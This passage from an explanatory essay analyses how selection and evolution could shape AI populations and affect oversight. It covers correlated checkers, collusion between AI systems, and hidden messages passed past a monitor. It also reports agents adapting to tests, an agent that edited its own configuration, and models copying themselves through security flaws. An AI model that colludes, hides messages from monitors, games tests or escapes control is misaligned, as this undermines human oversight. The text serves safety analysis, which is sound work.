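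Incomplete attempts at removal could make the problem worse by selecting for copies that evade it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that one in 1,000 escaped copies can evade removal and passes this ability on. If each round of removal destroys 99 per cent of the other copies but none of the evaders, the evaders' share of the survivors rises from 0.1 to 9 per cent after one round and to 91 per cent after two. The total number has then fallen by almost 99.9 per cent, but further rounds of the same treatment will have little effect.

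Boudry accepts this reasoning but expects an arms race in which neither side wins permanently. Computer viruses have not caused a global catastrophe in decades of competition with security software, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. People could also use docile AI systems to hunt the feral ones.

How reassuring this is depends on whether feral AI would resemble a parasite or a competitor. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, which limits the damage. That limit doesn't apply to a competitor, which benefits when its rival disappears, and competitive exclusion is common in nature. Feral systems would at first depend on people to run power stations and data centres, much as parasites depend on hosts. If they could replace that labour, they would become competitors for the same energy and materials. Müller and colleagues emphasise these shared resources. Boudry thinks a system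 could permanently defeat people only if it improved so fast that nobody had time to respond, and considers this very unlikely.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Two lineages can come to depend on each other as well as compete. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) suggest that people and AI could grow so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as a unit. Paul Rainey, who also ran the experiment with still and shaken vials, and Michael Hochberg compare this to earlier major transitions in evolution, such as the merger of two kinds of microbe that gave rise to the complex cells of animals and plants.

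*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists some early signs that people and AI may be forming a single evolutionary individual. AI influences whom people meet and what jobs they get, people's behaviour supplies training data for AI, and people increasingly rely on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs of dependence, but people also depend on writing and electricity without forming such an individual with them.

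The missing condition is joint reproduction. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) argues that the combination of human and AI would itself have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits. Rainey considers three ways in which AI might become involved. First, large AI systems that do not reproduce could change the selection acting on people, but this alone would not make the combination reproduce. Second, AI lineages that copy themselves could form partnerships with people, as the microbes that merged did with each other. Third, parents could pass AI systems on to their children as a regular part of the children's development.

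The last of these could produce evolution only if families had different AI systems, children inherited something of their parents' systems, and the differences affected how many children people had. At present, one company can update the same model for millions of users on the same day, and users can switch to a rival whenever they like, so selection between families has little to act on. Even a combination that evolved as a unit might not think as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation such a combination would need to become a single cognitive individual.

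A shared reproductive fate would reduce the conflict that worries Hendrycks, because the AI could spread only if its human partners did too. Dependence without that shared fate gives much weaker protection. Rainey gives the example of transmissible cancer, a lineage that arose inside another and turned against it. The tumour cells pass from one animal to the next and outlive the hosts they kill. An AI system that a company copies to millions of people likewise does not depend on any one of them, so it can keep spreading even if it harms some of its users.

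## What variety means for oversight, competition and accidents

When a company gives the same model to millions of people, all of them are exposed to the same faults. Using several different models should limit the damage and make oversight easier, because one model may detect a fault that another misses. But each model needs its own tests, and models that operate alongside each other can start to exploit each other.

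### Checkers that miss different faults

Suppose five AI systems check every piece of work, and each misses 10 per cent of faults. If they miss faults independently, all five miss a given fault with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they are identical, they all miss the same faults, so one in ten gets through.

Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose they share a blind spot in a fifth of cases, so that all five then catch the fault or all five miss it, and they work independently in the rest. The chance that a fault gets past them all is

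0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.02,

or about once in fifty. Almost all of this comes from the shared cases, so adding checkers hardly helps. Two checkers let through 2.8 per cent of faults, five let through 2.0 per cent, and a thousand would still let through 2.0 per cent. Halving the share of cases in which they act alike would halve the figure.

To estimate how often a fault will get past a whole group of checkers, a developer has to count the faults that all of them miss, because groups with the same correlation between pairs can differ in how often they all miss the same fault. In the last example, the correlation between any two checkers' misses is 0.2. Suppose instead that a tenth of faults are hard, and that each checker independently misses half of the hard faults and one in eighteen of the others. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, and the correlation is still about 0.2, but only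 one fault in 320 gets past all five. The data on deployed models mostly compare pairs, so they show that it is unsafe to assume independence but are not enough to estimate the group's risk.

A group of checkers that raises the alarm whenever any member does will raise more false alarms than a single checker. If five independent checkers each wrongly flag 5 per cent of good work, the group will wrongly flag about 23 per cent. Requiring three flags cuts this to about 0.1 per cent, but if each checker misses 10 per cent of faults, it also raises the share of faults the group misses from 0.001 per cent to about 0.9 per cent.

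Niche diversification does not automatically produce independent checkers. Careful and terse agents can occupy different niches but still run on the same model and have the same blind spots. Checkers that look for the same faults share a niche, so one type will probably displace the others if a developer copies only the best.

Fitness sharing could keep several types of checker in use by rewarding checkers most for finding faults that the others miss. But a developer can't reward a checker for catching a fault that nobody has noticed, so fitness sharing would reveal a blind spot common to all the checkers only if the developer planted faults there.

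Similar systems can also cause accidents by acting at the same time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, discuss the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues warn that such events could become worse if a few models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

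Variety would not prevent every accident of this kind. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until both had priced a biology textbook at $24 million. The loop only required each program to base its price on the other's, which different programs can do as easily as identical ones.

### Whether different systems collude less

Collusion is secret cooperation at someone else's expense. It matters for oversight because many safety methods rely on one AI system to expose the mistakes or deception of another. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that designers can make collusion fail even among systems much more capable than people. The essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the argument, which contrasts two sets of conditions.

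| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that works even if some refuse | A plan that fails if one refuses |
| Shared histories and goals | Different histories and conflicting goals |
| Free communication | A few restricted channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions with little visibility |
| Common knowledge of these conditions | Ignorance of them |

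In Drexler's design, some systems compete to propose plans, others look for problems in those plans, and people choose among them. Any one critic might expose a deceptive plan. Drexler adds that designers have other reasons to create the conditions in the right-hand column. For example, varied critics find more errors, and a fixed model that treats each problem afresh gives more stable results.

Having many systems is a better safeguard when they differ from one another, as with the five checkers. Suppose a deception works only if 20 systems all stay silent, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The deception succeeds 36 per cent of the time if the systems decide independently, but 95 per cent of the time if they are copies that always decide alike.

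Copies of a model may be able to cooperate without communicating. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a copy of itself might cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. They discuss this as a way to avoid conflict, but the same reasoning could lead copies to cover for each other.

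Some experimental evidence supports the point about similarity. Hammond and colleagues report a study by Motwani and colleagues in which one language model hid a message for another in ordinary text while an equally capable model monitored them. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 18 per cent, while the older GPT-2 could not do it. Success rose significantly when the two communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are now old, so the exact rates are less informative than the worrying trend of success increasing with capability.

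Evidence from real markets is more about the number of competitors than their variety. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, their margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors and by 9 per cent in non-monopoly markets overall. This fits Drexler's claim that small groups collude more easily, but it does not show whether different algorithms collude less than identical ones.

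A common objection is that systems with different goals can still gain by cooperating against people. Suppose two systems want the same computers for different purposes, and neither gets them while people remain in control. If they escape control together and toss a coin for the computers, each has an even chance of getting what it wants, so both prefer collusion. The coin toss would be worth nothing to them only if each system disliked the other's success as much as it valued its own.

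The objection does not defeat Drexler's case, which also relies on restricted communication and on systems knowing little about their situation. But a very capable system might find a channel its designers overlooked, or work out its situation from the problems it receives. AI critics that look for deception must also be good at reasoning about deception, which is a risky ability to build into a system that nobody fully trusts.

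Drexler argues that arrangements resistant to collusion are possible, but companies may not use them. Running one model in every role may be cheaper. Selection could also undo a good arrangement. If managers drop the checkers that delay releases and copy those that approve them, lenient checkers will spread. The result would resemble collusion, even without any agreement.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a more sweeping proposal. The researchers hold that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible, and they recommend a diverse ecosystem of AI systems that balance and correct one another. They also find that agents can influence each other without central control. But this influence could spread bad behaviour as well as correct it, so someone would still need to monitor its effects.

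### More types to test, and rare types to miss

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails in fewer than one use in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 representative tests without a failure. Twenty types of agent with nothing in common need about 60,000 tests. If the types share a base model, some results may carry over from one to another, but the types are also more likely to share blind spots.

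An average failure rate can hide a dangerous minority of agents. Suppose that 1 per cent of the agents in a population fail half of their tasks, and the rest fail one task in 1,000. The average failure rate is 0.6 per cent, which is within a limit of 1 per cent. A random sample of 50 agents has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of the dangerous agents. The sample would need 299 agents to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

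If a harmful type of agent does well only while it is rare, this negative frequency dependence can keep it at a low level indefinitely, so waiting for it to become more common may not help.

Agent types that pass tests individually can still fail when they interact. Twenty types form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which language-model agents share a resource such as a lake full of fish. The best of the 15 models studied prevented the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. The test had no inheritance or selection, so the result isn't evidence that overuse would spread in a population, but it does show why developers should test agents in groups.

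### Arms races and adaptation to tests

Hammond and colleagues expect aggression and deception to spread if developers select agents for doing better than their rivals, because one agent's loss is then another's gain. Suppose an agent can pay 1 unit to destroy 2 units of a rival's income, and developers select agents by how far their income exceeds the group average. In a group of *n* agents, the attack lowers the attacker's income by 1 and the average by 3/*n*, so the attacker gains relative to the average only if *n* is less than 3.

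In this example, an agent gains from sabotage in a contest between two agents but not in a larger group. Splitting a market into many niches with two competitors in each could therefore encourage sabotage, even though it reduces competition between the types. The calculation leaves out retaliation, which might discourage attacks.

Competition has produced unplanned abilities in experiments. Hammond and colleagues cite agents that learned to use tools in a simulated game of hide and seek, and an agent that learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. These agents changed through training, so the parasites in Tierra are better evidence that selection alone can produce free riders that no designer wanted, though the parasites were far simpler than current AI agents.

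A population can adapt to a test much as it adapts to a rival. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a case in which digital organisms evolved to behave differently when tested. This can happen even if no agent understands the test. If a developer deletes every agent that fails, any variant that happens to behave well only during the test will survive and leave copies.

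Evading a filter can make a harmful tactic less effective. Hammond and colleagues report a study of spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a financial market. Spoofers could adapt to a series of improved detectors, but their spoofing became less effective as they adapted. Similarly, spam with strange spellings gets past a filter but persuades fewer people. A filter can therefore reduce harm without eliminating the type of agent that causes it.

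A developer can check whether agents have merely adapted to its tests by keeping some tests in reserve and not using them to decide which agents to copy. Suppose agents fail 1 per cent of the tests used for that decision but 8 per cent of similar reserve tests. The gap suggests that the population has adapted to the tests rather than become safer. If the developer then deletes the agents that fail the reserve tests, those tests become part of selection too, and the developer needs new ones. Hammond and colleagues also suggest "honeypots", test situations in which an agent has reason to think that nobody is monitoring it.

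### Search without a fixed goal

Testing is even harder if nobody knows what kinds of agent a search will produce. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. Ordinary training usually rewards the designer's goal directly, as when a classifier is rewarded for accuracy, but in open-ended search the reward is often only a guess about which conditions might lead to something useful.

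Agents may also depart from the rewards of the search that produced them, as humans have. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but people use birth control and pursue art and justice. Ecoffet and colleagues regard much of this human behaviour as good, so they do not want every agent to stick to its original rewards. But a designer who allows such departures can't tell in advance whether they will be good or bad.

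Biology gives mixed evidence about how well people can steer such a process. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest failed to do so and damaged ecosystems. The breeders decided which foxes reproduced, while nobody controlled the toads after their release. These cases are analogies for the breeder and ecosystem settings, and software may respond differently.

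Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations, but they propose experiments that don't require a dangerous system. Researchers could copy a running search several times, continue each copy with different random numbers and measure how far the results diverge. They could also give a quality-diversity algorithm a list of niches to fill and a list of niches for which it must never find a good solution. Success would show that, at least in a small system, a designer can steer a creative search away from known dangers.

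Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that a safety approval can expire as a system changes. They define the estimated risk of a product *A* at time *t* as

*R*ₜ(*A*) = E[*h*(*A*) | *M*ₜ],

where *h*(*A*) is the harm it would do and *M*ₜ is what an observer has learned by then. The approval fails if the next product is below the accepted limit but a later one is above it. This can happen in an open-ended system, but it does not have to. A program could keep composing new kinds of melody forever without harming anyone.

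They also claim that no system can maximise safety, speed and novelty together. Their example is OpenClaw, an AI agent with a public registry of add-on skills. It reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days and its registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. Growth clearly outpaced security here, but that does not prove the trade-off is unavoidable. A better automatic check might make the registry safer without slowing it down.

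In another report, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly task to add instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The incident involved one agent and no selection, but any copies made during those weeks could have inherited the new instructions.

Sheth and colleagues discuss one safeguard that keeps exploration close to behaviour already known to be safe. But if each approved behaviour becomes the starting point for the next, twenty steps can take a search up to twenty times as far from the original behaviour as one step. Reviewers would need to compare new behaviour with the original safe examples as well as with the previous step.

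### Restricting replication

Müller and colleagues propose reducing the risks of evolvable AI by restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become a disadvantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they consider controlling reproduction most important and want that control to be centralised and complete.

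Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) worked out a similar idea in *Robot Evolution* for robots that could reproduce physically. Robots would reproduce only at a central facility, which could count them, limit daily production, test each new robot and stop production altogether. The facility could also control the supply of an essential ingredient to make reproduction elsewhere harder.

Anyone who has a model's weights and a computer to run them can make another copy, so a restriction on copying would have to bind cloud companies and the websites that host weights as well as developers. An inspector would need to know how many copies were running and who had authorised them. The number alone would be misleading, because a busy service may start and stop thousands of identical copies a day without any evolution.

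Incomplete control would favour the copies that escape it. Müller and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting security flaws, so a legal ban would also need technical enforcement. Control might also fail because owners refuse to switch their robots off. Eiben and colleagues suggest that this could help robots with lovable features, such as big eyes, to survive, but they have not tested the idea.

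Central control could also reduce useful variety. If a regulator approved only a few lineages, more of the systems in use would share the same blind spots.

### Keeping records of variants

If developers recorded the ancestry of their models, they could find the descendants of a faulty one and withdraw them. Rana and Singh would require developers of "high-impact" agentic systems to keep such records, covering prompts, memory, tools, adapters, merged models, reward models and settings. A company could also use the records to choose checkers. Five separately trained models are better for this than five fine-tuned copies of one model, although they share errors too.

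Such a scheme could fail because of gaps like those in Hugging Face's records, which omit many parents and do not cover distillation. The number of variants could also become unmanageable. The small experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues produced 1,751 prompts, and an agent that rewrites its memory after every task creates a new variant each time. Inheritance can also happen outside a developer's files, as in *TerraLingua*, where agents picked up ideas from texts that strangers had left in their world.

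Eiben and colleagues suggest inspecting a robot's genotype before building it and destroying the genotype if it fails a safety test. The comparison with genetic material is also limited here, because inspecting a large neural network's weights is not enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. Once someone discovers a fault, a lineage record shows where it may have spread.

### Changing what selection rewards

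Changing selection pressures means changing what leads people to copy a system or keep using it. This remedy has to bind customers, platforms and companies, since they decide what to pay for and copy. The direct experimental evidence for it comes from only one model and one kind of task. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for tokens, accuracy collapsed along with token use, because the two were correlated.

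Someone would have to set the prices carefully. Suppose a market charges 1 unit per token and *F* units per wrong answer. Based on the averages from that experiment, a careful agent of the kind that evolved under fines would pay about 443 + 0.06*F* per question, and a terse one from the token market would pay about 160 + 0.90*F*. The careful agent pays less only if *F* is above about 337. If customers check just one answer in ten, the fine for each error they catch has to be above about 3,370.

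These figures are only a guide, because a market with both charges might produce agents that do better than either type. They also cover only accuracy and cost. To notice a harmful side effect, a company would have to monitor traits that it neither rewards nor penalises, and it may not know which ones to monitor.

### Thresholds for evolvability

Rana and Singh argue that regulators need a repeatable way to decide when an AI system can evolve enough to require special controls. They propose assessing five properties. The table applies this assessment to the market of Pilgrim and colleagues and to the OpenClaw agent that changed its own settings.

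| Property | Simulated market | OpenClaw agent |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new instances without supervision | Yes, the program replaces bankrupt agents | Not reported |
| Keeps changes that copies can inherit | Yes, in prompts | Yes, in a configuration file |
| Produces variation | Yes, a language model rewrites prompts | Yes, the agent adds instructions |
| Faces selection | Yes, through profit and bankruptcy | Not reported |
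| Can act on outside systems | No, it can only submit answers | Yes, on its user's computer |

The simulated market has a complete evolutionary loop but could hardly harm anyone outside the experiment, whereas the OpenClaw agent could do real damage with only part of a loop. The number of properties a system has would therefore be a poor measure of its danger. An assessor would also have to consider what the system can reach and how quickly any missing parts of the loop could be added.

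Most of the release conditions that Rana and Singh call thresholds are rules without numbers. Agents must run in an isolated environment, must not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and must pass shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions. Each variant must carry a signature that the developer can revoke, and an independent log must record risky actions.

Realised heritability, a measure used by animal breeders, could supply a number. Suppose that agents in a population give misleading answers 10 per cent of the time on average, and those chosen as parents do so 20 per cent of the time. If their offspring do so 14 per cent of the time, they have inherited 4 of the parents' 10 extra percentage points, so the realised heritability is 0.4. A regulator could require closer supervision above a certain value. The developer would also need a neutral comparison, such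 as the one Pilgrim and colleagues used, to keep biased mutations from distorting the result.

Any such limit would give developers a reason to stay just below it. A company might split one system into several parts, each of which passes on its own, or keep an agent's inherited notes on a website that the assessment doesn't cover. Small developers and criminals might fall outside the rules for high-impact systems. Rana and Singh proposed the assessment in a letter without data, so nobody yet knows how well it would work. Researchers could try it on the starting conditions of finished experiments and check whether it identifies the populations that went on to evolve.
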